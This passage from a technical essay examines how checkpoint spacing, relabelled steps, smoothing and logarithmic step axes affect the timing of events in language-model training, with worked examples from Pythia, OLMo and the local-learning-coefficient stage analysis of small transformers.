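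The runs also seem to differ in their loss on held-out text. At step 1,000, the new model's loss differs by 0.287 from that of the released 160M model trained on the deduplicated data, but from step 2,000 onwards the two stay within 0.056 of each other. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the loss that Dahiya and Blondin measured on a fixed text sample for the released 160M model fell by 0.594. The gap at step 1,000 is about half that decrease, so one run could easily have been a few hundred steps ahead of the other shortly before the dip.

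The new date also has limits. Soon after the minimum, at step 3,000, the checkpoint spacing widens to 200 steps, so a recovery after that point can be dated only to within 200 steps. Accuracy also differs very little between neighbouring checkpoints near the bottom of a dip, so noise partly determines which one is lowest, and saving more checkpoints doesn't remove that noise.

The dip itself is well established. Dahiya and Blondin also found it in nine other 160M runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights. These runs don't show its timing any more precisely, because their checkpoints were saved at the same 154 steps, according to EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*.

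The paper's main claim is that some attention heads copy the repeated name, causing the wrong answers, before another head develops that suppresses the name in the finished model. The released checkpoints are close enough together to establish this order, because it takes only one checkpoint where the first mechanism is working and the second is almost absent, however far away the next checkpoint is. At step 2,000, replacing the copying heads' output with an average from other prompts already improved the 160M model's preference for the correct name, while the head that later suppresses the repeated name directed less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention.

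The spacing does matter for the recovery. By step 3,000 the suppressing head directed 85% of its attention to that mention, and accuracy had begun to recover. Both changes happened between the same two checkpoints, so their timing can't show whether the head changed first. Dahiya and Blondin put the finished model's version of this head into the step-2,000 model, and accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. This is much better evidence that the head contributes to the recovery than the timing is, although the swap closed only 35% of the difference in preference score between the step-2,000 model and the finished one.

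For the 1B model, they compared the suppressing head only at step 1,000 and at the end of training, and they acknowledge that these measurements don't show the shape of its development. They also list the 1,000-step spacing among the paper's limitations.

### Relabelled steps and missing files

A checkpoint's name may not match the true number of updates. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-410M*, a model card for the early version of the suite, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens, twice the batch size of the other models. These three models trained for 71,500 steps, with a checkpoint every 500. EleutherAI then renamed their checkpoints to match the other models, so `step1000` comes from step 500.

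The checkpoint labels are aligned by the amount of text read, which is reasonable for comparing model sizes. But an analyst who plots a loss by actual step and a checkpoint measurement by label will place simultaneous events at different positions, because step 4,000 of the loss log matches the checkpoint labelled 8,000. The same plot can also make separate events look simultaneous. An event at step 4,000 in the log and another at the checkpoint labelled 4,000 would appear at the same position, although the model read about 8.4 billion tokens between them.

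The early version also had no checkpoints before the one labelled 1,000, so every change in the first 2.1 billion tokens falls in a single interval. EleutherAI retrained the suite with a uniform batch size and added the early checkpoints. It found no difference in benchmark performance between the versions. The old models are still available, so a study needs to name the version it used.

Checkpoint files can also go missing. siqi-zz pointed out a gap of 800 billion tokens between checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model from the research institute AI2, in a post on the model's page titled *Why is there no intermediate checkpoint between 500B-1300B?* A maintainer replied that the team had lost a range of data. The gap is more than two and a half times as long as an entire Pythia run. If one ability appeared at 550 billion tokens and another at 1,250 billion, both would first be visible at the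 same checkpoint.

The thread also includes a report of missing early checkpoints and another user's request for some from before 84 billion tokens. Pythia has about 50 checkpoints in that range, and the induction-head transition that Olsson and colleagues described was over by 5 billion tokens. If the first available OLMo-1B checkpoint comes later than that, a curve that is already high there can show that induction heads had formed by that point, but not when they formed.

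### Do the geometric phases coincide with memorization?

A recent claim about Pythia shows how much depends on where in training an event falls. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, divide training into three phases. They feed text to a model, collect the vector it computes for the last token of each sequence, and measure how these vectors spread out. One of their measures is the effective rank:

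RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of total variance along direction i. If four directions have equal shares and the rest have none, RankMe is 4.

The effective rank collapses in a short "warmup" phase, then grows in an "entropy-seeking" phase and shrinks again in a "compression-seeking" phase. The abstract describes the middle phase as "coinciding with peak n-gram memorization". To measure memorization, Li and colleagues compare the model's predictions with those of a simple program that finds the longest matching stretch of text in the training data and predicts whatever usually follows it. A high rank correlation between the two means the model relies heavily on short-range statistics. In five Pythia models, from 1B to 12B, this correlation peaks towards the end of the middle phase.

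Both curves come from saved checkpoints, so any offset smaller than the spacing can disappear. Suppose the memorization peak and the turn from growth to compression appear at the same checkpoint, and the analyst has measured every released one. Either event could have happened anywhere between the two neighbouring checkpoints:

| Shared checkpoint | Possible range of each event | Largest possible ratio between their dates |
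|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 4,000 to 6,000 | 1.5 |
| 20,000 | 19,000 to 21,000 | 1.1 |

The released checkpoints are more than close enough together to time a turn at step 20,000. With a turn at step 2,000, the peak could come well before or well after it. If the analyst used only checkpoints whose step numbers double each time, a turn that appears at step 16,000 could lie anywhere between steps 8,000 and 32,000.

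Checkpoint spacing also matters more for the claim that memorization peaks late in the middle phase than for the weaker claim that it peaks at some point during that phase. The weaker claim requires only that the peak fall between the phase's two boundaries. A long phase contains many checkpoints, so shifting the peak by one checkpoint would rarely move it out of the phase. But a peak near the end is close to a boundary, and the same shift could move it into the compression-seeking phase.

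Even with perfectly spaced checkpoints, the timing of the memorization peak would be uncertain, because the curve levels off or falls only slightly afterwards. A small error at one checkpoint can therefore move the highest measured point by several intervals.

The broad claim is also easier to satisfy by chance than it may seem. If we take the middle phase to run from step 1,000 to step 10,000, it covers 41% of the logarithmic range from step 512 to the end of training, so an unrelated peak placed at random on that scale would land in it 41% of the time. Five unrelated peaks would all land there only about 1% of the time, but the five Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so they aren't five independent tests. Li and colleagues did find the three phases in OLMo-2, a separate model family trained on different data, but they made the memorization comparison on Pythia.

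They describe their findings as primarily correlational. They also built a small mathematical model in which the three phases appear when some tokens are much more common than others and the network has fewer internal dimensions than tokens to predict. There, common tokens separate first and rare ones later, which could explain why networks learn short-range statistics early. The model makes a broad overlap between memorization and the middle phase credible, but it doesn't determine how far apart the memorization peak and the end of that phase are.

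## What a logarithmic step axis does to the timing and shape of events

Even when checkpoints are close enough to separate two changes, a logarithmic step axis can put them at almost the same place on the page. If the axis runs from step t₀ to step T, step t lies at this fraction of its width:

position(t) = ln(t/t₀)/ln(T/t₀)

On a logarithmic axis, equal ratios of steps take up equal distances. If the axis for the example run goes from step 1 to step 50,000, step 224 is halfway across and step 25,000 is 93.6% of the way across, so the second half of training gets only 6.4% of the width. Step 0 has no position because its logarithm is minus infinity, so whoever makes the plot has to leave out the untrained model or put it at an arbitrary position.

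Near step t, one more step adds 1/(t ln(T/t₀)) to the position, compared with 1/(T − t₀) on a linear axis. The two are equal at

t = (T − t₀)/ln(T/t₀)

which is about step 4,600 in the example run. Compared with a linear axis, the log axis magnifies everything before that step and compresses everything after it. At step 100 it magnifies 46 times, and at step 40,000 it shrinks distances to about 12% of their linear size. The next table shows what this does to a gap of 300 steps on a plot 800 pixels wide.

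| Steps of the two events | Distance on a linear axis | Distance on a log axis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 400 | 4.8 pixels | 103 pixels |
| 1,000 and 1,300 | 4.8 pixels | 19 pixels |
| 8,000 and 8,300 (A and B) | 4.8 pixels | 2.7 pixels |
| 40,000 and 40,300 | 4.8 pixels | 0.6 pixels |

Plotted lines are often about 2 pixels thick, so on the log axis the peak of A and the jump in B nearly touch. Even the false 690-step gap from smoothing both curves with an EMA (β = 0.99) would be only 6 pixels wide.

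The distance between A and B also depends on where the log axis starts. Steps 1 to 1,000 take up 64% of the width of an axis that starts at step 1. If the axis starts at step 1,000 instead, A and B are 7.5 pixels apart, which is more than on a linear axis over the same range.

A logarithmic axis also spaces the readings unevenly. The example run logs every 10 steps, so its first reading after step 0 is already 21% of the way across. The 2,500 readings from the second half of training fall in the last 51 pixels, where their noise merges into a solid band and a brief event would be very hard to see.

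*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tracks a quantity called the gap ratio in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The ratio rises from step 1,000 to step 5,000, stays high until step 7,000 and collapses by step 9,000. These three phases take up 50%, 25% and 25% of the width of a linear axis over that range, but 73%, 15% and 11% of a log axis. The log axis therefore makes the collapse look shorter than the plateau, although both last 2,000 steps.

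The paper also reports that the collapse began at about step 7,500, give or take 300 steps, in all four runs. That 600-step range covers 7.5% of the linear axis but only 3.6% of the log axis, so the runs would look about twice as consistent on the log axis.

### What a linear axis crowds together

A linear axis instead squeezes early events together. On an 800-pixel linear axis, steps 100 and 900 are only 13 pixels apart, compared with 162 on the log axis. If one curve drops at step 100 and another at step 900, both seem on the linear axis to drop as soon as training starts, although the second took nine times as long. On a linear plot of Pythia's whole run, its first eleven checkpoints, up to step 512, would fit into 3 pixels.

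A log axis is most useful when change slows down as training goes on. Suppose a loss falls as t^−0.1, so it drops by about 7% each time the step number doubles. Between step 1 and step 50,000 it falls to about a third of its starting value, and half of that decrease happens by step 55. Those first 55 steps take up about 0.1% of the width of a linear plot and 37% of the width of a log plot.

A log axis also makes runs with different speeds easier to compare. If everything in one run happens 1.7 times earlier than in another, its curves have the same shape but lie a fixed distance to the left. On the 800-pixel axis, that distance is about 38 pixels, whether the event happens at step 500 or step 5,000 in the slower run. On a linear axis, the distance would be ten times larger for the later event. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads shift earlier by about a factor of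 1.7 when the batch is four times larger.

These are good reasons to use a log axis for comparing proportions, but a causal claim usually concerns a delay. If A brings about B through later weight updates, the natural measure is the number of updates between them. On the log axis, the same 300 updates span 103 pixels at one point in the run and less than one pixel at another.

### Why late events look sharp

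An event that lasts Δt steps around step t takes up about Δt/(t ln(T/t₀)) of the log axis, as long as Δt is much smaller than t. An event of a given length therefore looks sharper the later it happens. Curve A's bump, at step 8,000, is 471 steps wide at half its height and appears as a spike about 4 pixels wide. If the same bump were centred on step 500, it would be a gentle hill 76 pixels wide.

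The effect is strongest for slow changes that last the whole run. Suppose a test score rises in a straight line from 0% at the start to 100% at step 50,000. It reaches 10% at step 5,000, which is already 79% of the way across the log axis. The other 90% of the improvement appears in the last fifth of the plot. The curve looks flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply, as if the model had suddenly acquired the ability. A second, unrelated score that also rose steadily would seem to start rising sharply at the same moment.

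In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but learns to answer new ones correctly only much later. Plots of grokking often use a logarithmic step axis. If training runs for 1,000,000 steps and accuracy on new examples climbs from step 100,000 until the end, the climb lasts for 90% of training but fills only one sixth of an axis that starts at step 1.

*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) gives a less extreme example from a real run of 50,000 steps, in which a model learned to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. Its loss dropped suddenly at about step 15,000. The researchers examined the model at step 4,000 and at the end of the run to find out what had changed.

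| | Step | Position on a linear axis | Position on a log axis from step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Before" model | 4,000 | 8% | 77% |
| Drop in loss | 15,000 | 30% | 89% |
| "After" model | 50,000 | 100% | 100% |

The log axis puts the two examined models at nearly equal distances from the drop, although one is 11,000 steps before it and the other is 35,000 steps after it. It also makes the drop look like the last event in training, although 70% of the run came after it.

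### Five per cent of log-training steps

People can therefore agree about a curve and still disagree about how sudden its changes are. In the discussion below Järviniemi's (2024) *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, two participants discussed phase transitions, a physics term that researchers use loosely for sudden changes in training. One thought that most of them happen over relatively few steps. The other replied that all known cases seem to take up a fairly large fraction of log-training steps, perhaps more than 5%.

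On the log axis of the example run, moving right by 5% of the width multiplies the step number by 50,000^0.05, or 1.72. A transition of that width would last about 7,200 steps, or 14% of the run, if it began at step 10,000, but only about 72 steps, or 0.14% of the run, if it began at step 100. Both commenters can therefore be right about the same transition.

The induction-head transition that Olsson and colleagues described is an example. In four of their full-scale models, the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens covers about 2,400 steps. This window is less than 2% of training but takes up nearly 6% of a log axis that starts at step 1.

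The 5% figure was the commenter's rough impression, written with a question mark. It also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the transition. If the axis starts at step 100 instead of step 1, 5% of the width is a factor of 1.36. If the axis starts at the first token, with a million tokens per step, 5% is a factor of 3.4. Training for longer also lowers the fraction, because the axis grows while the transition stays the same. The commenter made an exception for extreme runs, such as a tiny model trained on 10^20 tokens. Giving the ratio between the last and first steps of a transition avoids these problems, as long as steps are counted from zero.

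Checkpoints at doubling steps can also produce a fraction above 5% on their own, because the line between two consecutive checkpoints covers 6.4% of the example run's log axis even if the change was instantaneous.

Step count is also an imperfect measure of training progress, because one update can move the weights much further than another. Chen and colleagues considered whether larger updates could explain the abrupt change in their BERT runs by fitting learning that would normally take many steps into a few. The planned step size gave no reason to suspect this, because the warm-up at the start of training was long over and the step size was decreasing steadily. But other factors can also affect how far an update moves the weights.

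They therefore plotted the run against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting weights, and the length of the path they travelled. The change was abrupt on all three axes. The path length is the most convincing, because unusually large updates would have stretched the change out along that axis. The result makes larger updates an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the change would look equally abrupt on a log-step axis.

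### How the steepest point moves

A log axis can't reverse the order of two fixed points, because a later step always lies further to the right. But it can change which point on a curve is the steepest. Write u = ln t for the horizontal position, leaving out the constant scale. By the chain rule,

df/du = t · f′(t)

where f′(t) is the ordinary slope per step. The log plot multiplies each slope by the step number, so the later part of a rise gains more steepness than the earlier part, and the steepest point moves later.

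For a smooth rise whose slope follows a bell curve centred on step μ with standard deviation σ, the new position has an exact formula. The steepest point on the log plot is where t · f′(t) is largest, which means

f′(t) + t · f″(t) = 0

For the bell curve, f″(t)/f′(t) = −(t − μ)/σ². Substituting this gives t² − μt − σ² = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (μ + √(μ² + 4σ²))/2

With μ = 8,000 and σ = 2,000, the rise is steepest at step 8,000 on a linear axis and at about step 8,472 on a log axis. For a narrow rise, the shift is roughly σ²/μ, so it grows with the square of the width. The jump in B happens within one step, so it appears at step 8,300 on both axes. The next table compares this jump with rises of different widths, all centred on step 8,000.

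| Standard deviation σ of the rise | Steepest on a log axis | Relative to the jump in B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8,005 | 295 before |
| 1,000 | 8,123 | 177 before |
| 1,578 | 8,300 | at the same step |
| 2,000 | 8,472 | 172 after |
| 4,000 | 9,657 | 1,357 after |

On a linear axis, each of these rises is steepest 300 steps before B. On a log axis, the steepest point of one rise coincides with B, and those of two others come after it. A researcher who dates a gradual improvement by its steepest point could therefore get the order wrong by reading it from a log plot or by calculating the slope with respect to ln t.

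Peaks and dips stay at the same step on a logarithmic axis, because the slope at a peak or dip is zero and remains zero when multiplied by the step number. Threshold crossings also stay at their true steps, because the axis doesn't change the height of the curve. The peak of A is at step 8,000 in both plots, and the point where A rises most steeply moves by only about 3 steps because the bump is narrow.

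A plateau stays at the same steps on a logarithmic axis only if the curve is level there. Many analysts call a stretch a plateau when its slope is below some small limit, but the slope depends on the axis. A loss that falls by 0.001 every 1,000 steps has a slope of −0.001 per unit of ln t at step 1,000, and of −0.04 at step 40,000. With a limit of 0.01, the first would count as a plateau and the second would not, although the loss is falling equally fast per step. Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries at plateaus and take the slope of the local learning coefficient in log time, so their boundaries could depend on the choice of axis.

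### How a steady decay turns into a transition

A log axis can also make a transition appear in a curve that has no special moment at all. The simplest example is exponential decay:

f(t) = e^(−t/τ)

This might describe how far a score still is from its final value. The curve loses the same proportion of what remains in every equal stretch of training, so no stretch differs from any other except in scale. On a linear axis it falls fastest at the very start and slows down continuously from there. On a log axis its slope is

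df/du = −(t/τ) e^(−t/τ)

The factor t/τ keeps the slope small early on, and the factor e^(−t/τ) makes it small again late in training. The slope is steepest where t = τ, when 37% of the original distance remains. The curve is now S-shaped and drops around step τ.

For τ = 5,000, the curve has lost only 1% of its height by step 50, which is 36% of the way across the axis of the example run. It has lost 10% by step 527 and 90% by step 11,513. The curve looks like a long plateau, a drop around step 5,000 and a second plateau. The drop looks like a transition because the log axis puts a long flat stretch before it, even though the part from 10% to 90% takes up more of the log plot (29%) than of the linear one (22%).

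Biophysicists use the same effect on purpose to study ion channels, pores in cell membranes that open and close at random. *Single-channel kinetics of BK (Slo1) channels* gives an example with a million simulated closed periods that last 1 millisecond on average. Their histogram falls exponentially on a linear axis, but with logarithmic bins it peaks at 1 millisecond, so a researcher can read the time constant from the peak.

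*Allosteric activation of vinculin by talin*, a study of how long a protein stays attached, derives the shape of this peak with x = ln t:

g(x) = exp(x − x₀ − exp(x − x₀)), where x₀ = ln t₀

Here t₀ is the time constant. Apart from its sign, this expression is the slope of the decaying curve above. A mixture of two exponential distributions gives the sum of two such peaks, which helps researchers see how many processes are involved. The peak measures a rate. It doesn't mean that a channel is especially likely to open after 1 millisecond, because in an exponential distribution the chance of opening in the next instant never changes. Likewise, a steep drop at step τ in a training plot may reflect only how fast the curve decays.

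Unrelated decays can easily seem to coincide on a logarithmic axis. Suppose one measure decays with a time constant of 3,000 steps and another with 4,000. On a linear axis, neither curve shows a distinct event. On the 800-pixel log axis, each seems to have a transition about 230 pixels wide, and the centres are only 21 pixels apart. Most readers would call these changes simultaneous. Even if one time constant were twice the other, the centres would be 51 pixels apart and the two drops would mostly overlap. Similar time constants are unsurprising within a run, because the same learning rate scales the updates to every part of the network.

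The log axis can also make a single process look like two events in sequence. Suppose a weight approaches its final value exponentially with a time constant of 8,000 steps. On a log axis, its error seems to drop around step 8,000. A loss proportional to the square of that error decays twice as fast, since (e^(−t/τ))² = e^(−2t/τ), and seems to drop around step 4,000. A reader could conclude that the loss improved first and the weight followed 4,000 steps later, even though both curves reflect the same movement of the weight.

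### Which curves this happens to

The exponential is one example of a curve that starts with a finite slope, slows down steadily and approaches a final level. For any such curve, t · f′(t) is zero at the start, because t is zero there, and returns to zero at the end. The log plot is therefore steepest somewhere in between, while the linear plot is steepest at the start.

A pure power law has no S shape on a log axis because its slope on a linear axis is infinite at zero. For f(t) = t^(−α), with α greater than zero, the slope on a log axis is −α t^(−α), so the curve is steepest at the left edge and flattens from there.

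A small offset changes that. The curve f(t) = (1 + t/s)^(−α) starts with a finite slope, stays nearly flat while t is much smaller than s, and behaves like a power law once t is much larger than s. On a logarithmic step axis, it is steepest at t = s/α.

Zhang and Sui (2024) use a curve of this kind in *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective* to explain what they call a phase transition. They point to published plots in which a language model's loss stays flat, falls steeply and flattens again as the amount of training data grows on a log axis. They find this pattern counterintuitive because, based on theory, they expect the loss to decrease continuously.

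Their explanation starts from a layer of N neurons, of which each training example activates about c. The share of neurons that no example has yet activated is

(1 + cD/(bN))^(−b)

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant that gives unused neurons some chance of being activated. This share falls fastest at the first example and more slowly ever after. The formula contains no threshold, and the apparent transition comes from the axis. Zhang and Sui do say that it appears when the data size is on a log axis, but the word "transition" still suggests that something in the network changes abruptly.

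They place the drop near D = bN/c, but on a log axis their formula is steepest at D = N/c. With their illustrative values (N = 10^11, c = 10^5 and b = 10^3), bN/c is a billion examples and N/c is a million.

Some drops on a log axis are not illusions of this kind. An exponential decay that starts at step 0 falls from 90% to 10% of its height over a factor of about 22 in step number. A drop that covers the same distance within a factor of 1.72, the 5% from the comment, is far too narrow to be such a decay. A drop can also come from a decay that starts late. If a loss is flat until step 8,300 and then decays with a time constant of 1,000 steps, it is steepest on both linear and log axes at step 8,300, where the loss actually began to change.

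The drop in the matrix-completion run also passes this check, so the delay before it was real. A plain exponential decay with its steepest point on a log axis at step 15,000 would have covered 23% of the improvement by step 4,000. But *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* reports that in this early phase the model copied the numbers it was given and put 0 for every missing one, so it had not begun to solve the part of the task that it later mastered.

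## A worked case: stage boundaries from the local learning coefficient

Checkpoint spacing, smoothing and the choice of time axis all affect the stage boundaries in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Hoogland and colleagues place these boundaries at plateaus of the local learning coefficient (LLC), then look for changes in the network that coincide with the stages between them. In an earlier version of the title, they wrote that degeneracy "drives" development. In the 2025 version, they replaced "drives" with "and", and they describe the evidence for a link as suggestive in the abstract.

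They applied the method to two small transformers. One is a language model with two layers and about 3 million weights. The other is a regression model with about 50,000 weights, trained to infer a linear rule from examples, the same kind of task that Carroll and colleagues used.

### What the LLC measures

Some small changes to a network's weights raise the loss, and others make no difference. The LLC describes how quickly the set of harmless changes shrinks as the limit on extra loss gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above a minimum. For small ε,

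V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, and c and m are constants. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds 1/2 to the LLC, however steep the rise. If the loss rises with the fourth power, the direction adds 1/4, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ therefore has an LLC of 1, compared with 3/2 if all three terms were squares. A low LLC means the loss surface is highly degenerate, with many ways to change the weights that barely raise the loss.

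Nobody can calculate the LLC of a transformer exactly, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate it by random sampling:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

The sampler starts from the checkpoint's weights and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move towards lower loss, random noise and a pull of strength γ back to the starting weights. nβ controls how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss. For the language model, nβ was 21.7, so a change of 1 in the LLC corresponds to a change of about 0.05 nats in the average loss increase. The sampler ran 20 separate chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint.

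Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is usually not at one during training. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates when the pull was strong enough, and they describe the reason as an open question. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same language-model run in more detail in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They can't guarantee that the values are accurate, but they have reason to think the estimates are in the right order. That is enough to find a peak, which only has to be higher than its neighbours, but not to find a stretch where the LLC rises unusually slowly, because that depends on the size of the differences.

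### From estimates to boundaries

The idea of using plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. When Bayesian inference has n examples, it favours regions of weight space with a low value of

nℓ + λ ln n

where ℓ is the loss in the region and λ is its LLC. A region with lower loss but a higher LLC wins once there are enough examples. If its loss is lower by 0.01 and its LLC is higher by 10, the switch comes at about 9,100 examples. The LLC is then steady before the switch, changes quickly and is steady again afterwards. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues use this process only as an analogy.

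Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint.
2. Fit a lightly smoothed curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process.
3. Calculate the slope of the fitted curve with respect to ln t, where t is the training step.
4. Mark a boundary where the slope is zero, or where its absolute value has a local minimum below a small tolerance.

They chose ln t because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training goes on. They also state that the boundaries are sensitive to the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice between t and ln t, and the tolerance. Once someone fixes these settings, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

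The language model trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The team saved a snapshot every 10 steps but used one every 100 steps for most of the analysis. Boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 divide training into five stages, LM1 to LM5. A spacing of 100 steps is 11% of the step number at the first boundary and 0.6% at the last.

The regression model trained for 500,000 steps, with boundaries at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 separating stages LR1 to LR5. It has only 190 checkpoints, of which 100 are evenly spaced, about 5,000 steps apart, and 90 are logarithmically spaced, each roughly 15% later than the last. Near the first boundary, the logarithmic checkpoints are about 150 steps apart. Near step 40,000, neighbouring checkpoints can be up to 5,000 steps apart, or 13% of the step number. The evenly spaced checkpoints locate the last boundary to within about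 2%.

### Which boundaries depend on the time axis

The choice between t and ln t can move a near-plateau, where the curve slows down without turning, but it doesn't move peaks or troughs.

Suppose the slope in ln t is lowest at step μ and twice as large w steps to either side:

slope in ln t = a(1 + ((t − μ)/w)²)

Dividing by t gives the slope per step, which is lowest at

t = √(μ² + w²)

The near-plateau therefore moves later, and a wider one moves further. The next table shows what type each boundary appears to be, based on the LLC's net change in each stage. The last column shows where the boundary would fall if slopes were measured per step, with w set to half the boundary's step number for illustration.

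| Boundary | LLC change before | LLC change after | Type | With slopes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 900 | +26.4 | +22.5 | near-plateau | about 1,010 |
| Language, 6,500 | +22.5 | −1.57 | peak | 6,500 |
| Language, 8,500 | −1.57 | +8.62 | trough | 8,500 |
| Language, 17,000 | +8.62 | +1.77 | near-plateau | about 19,000 |
| Regression, 1,000 | +21.4 | +149 | near-plateau | about 1,120 |
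| Regression, 40,000 | +149 | −12.3 | peak | 40,000 |
| Regression, 126,000 | −12.3 | −44.1 | near-plateau | about 141,000 |
| Regression, 320,000 | −44.1 | +3.56 | trough | 320,000 |

Four of the eight boundaries would stay put, and the other four would move by about 12%. The near-plateaus also depend on the tolerance. If it is too strict, the boundary disappears and two stages merge, while a loose tolerance can add boundaries wherever the curve slows slightly.

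### Which boundaries depend on smoothing

Smoothing can distort peaks and troughs, especially the pair at steps 6,500 and 8,500. The stage between them, LM3, is a separate stage because the LLC falls by 1.57, after rising by almost 49 in the first two stages. That fall corresponds to a change of about 0.07 nats in the quantity the sampler measures.

A simple curve shows how much smoothing the stage can survive. Suppose the slope of the LLC around LM3 is proportional to (t − 6,500)(t − 8,500), so the curve has its peak and trough at the published steps. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h adds h² to this product, which moves the two turning points to

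t = 7,500 ± √(1,000² − h²)

With h = 500, the peak and trough are at about steps 6,630 and 8,370. With h = 800, they are at 6,900 and 8,100, and the fall between them is only 22% of its original size. At h = 1,000, they merge into a single plateau at step 7,500, and with heavier smoothing the LLC rises throughout, so this stage can be identified only with lighter smoothing. A Gaussian process weights the estimates differently, but it can also erase a brief fall.

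Light smoothing causes a different problem late in the run. By then, checkpoints 100 steps apart are very close together on a logarithmic scale, so small errors in the LLC become large errors in the slope. If noise changes the difference between two neighbouring estimates by 0.1, the slope in ln t between them is wrong by 0.9 at step 900 and by 40 at step 40,000. The true average slope in LM5 is only about 1.6. The fitted curve averages out much of this noise, but the remaining noise can easily create or remove a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues note that LM5 might contain further stages, but they draw no conclusion because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training.

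### The same random seed at every checkpoint

Even before the Gaussian-process fit, the LLC curve is smoother than independent estimates would be, because Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before each estimate. The sampler therefore uses the same batches of data and adds the same noise to the weights at every checkpoint.

Two neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so the same random numbers produce similar errors in their estimates. If each error has standard deviation σ and the correlation between the two is ρ, the error in their difference has standard deviation

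σ√(2(1 − ρ))

With independent seeds, ρ is 0 and the result is 1.41σ. If a shared seed raises ρ to 0.9, the result is 0.45σ, so the curve jitters less than a third as much. Statisticians often use common random numbers this way when they care more about a difference than about the exact values.

A shared seed does not mix readings from different steps as a moving average does, so it causes no lag and does not spread a sudden jump into earlier checkpoints. Any constant part of the error also leaves the slope unchanged. But the error can drift as the weights change, and a slow drift looks like a slow change in the LLC, so a smooth curve is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

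Hoogland and colleagues compared the two approaches on the regression task. Different seeds gave noisier curves of the same overall shape, and the difference was barely noticeable except towards the end of training. They also report that estimates for the regression model have an average standard deviation of 4.2 across seeds. The LLC rises by 149 in LR2, so seed noise can hardly matter there. The final rise, in LR5, is only 3.56, which is less than the typical error of one estimate. This rise makes step 320,000 a trough.

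### At a boundary or during a stage

Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in each model after they had found the boundaries. For the language model, they matched these changes to the five stages:

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned bigrams, or which token usually follows another |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
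| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | They found no significant change |

The evidence is strongest at step 900, where several changes line up with the boundary. Around that step, the model's predictions come closest to the bigram statistics, 0.3 nats from the best possible score. Removing information about token positions makes almost no difference to the loss until then. Scores on common three- and four-token sequences also start to improve there. These changes are not independent, since a model needs position information to learn such sequences, but their timing is much more specific than just falling within LM2.

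A change that falls within a stage is weaker evidence, because the five stages cover the whole run. On a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 50,000, LM2 takes up 32% of the range and LM3 only 4%. If six unrelated changes fell at random on that scale, there would be a 90% chance of at least one in LM2 and a 23% chance of at least one in LM3. A single random change has only a 3% chance of falling within 10% of the boundary at step 900, and a 13% chance of falling that close to any of the four boundaries.

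The match in LM3 is not good evidence because the previous-token heads don't develop only during that short stage. Their scores rise over both LM3 and LM4, and some heads in the first layer already attend more to the previous token in LM2. The future previous-token and induction heads also begin to work together near the start of LM2. Hoogland and colleagues therefore suggest that the foundations of the mechanism exist before any clear change in attention patterns or predictions. The stage names describe only when certain scores rise most visibly.

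The LLC of the whole model does not separate some events within LM4. Wang and colleagues found that the model's two induction heads form several thousand steps apart. When they measured the LLC for the weights of these two heads alone, using computer code as the test data, the curve had a turning point when in-context learning stopped improving. This match is more precise than saying that induction heads form at some point in LM4, but they had to choose both the weights and the data to obtain it.

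### The regression model's long second stage

In the regression model, LR1 ends at step 1,000. During this stage the model learns to ignore the examples and predict zero, which is the best guess without them. Its predictions are closest to zero slightly after the boundary.

In LR2, from step 1,000 to step 40,000, the model learns to use the examples. This stage covers a factor of 40 in step number, or 43% of a logarithmic scale that starts at step 100, so a match with it is easy to obtain by chance. In-context learning appears in the first half of the stage, well before the boundary at step 40,000.

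Other changes in LR2 have no boundary of their own. At about step 23,000, the model stops getting better at using later examples to refine its answer, although it keeps improving on the early ones. Around the same step, it finishes recovering its accuracy on moderately unusual inputs. Hoogland and colleagues write that performance on extreme inputs may reveal further stages within LR2 and LR3, so they don't claim that the LLC finds every important change.

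Hoogland and colleagues associate LR3 and LR4 (steps 40,000 to 320,000) with worse performance on unusually large inputs and a collapse of many normalization-layer weights to zero. The collapse could help explain why the LLC falls, because weights that no longer affect the output make the loss surface more degenerate. But in the last part of the network, the collapse begins towards the end of LR2, before the LLC turns down at step 40,000. They treat the explanation as a conjecture and say that a causal link is beyond the paper's scope. They found no significant change corresponding to LR5.

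### Five seeds and a model with one layer

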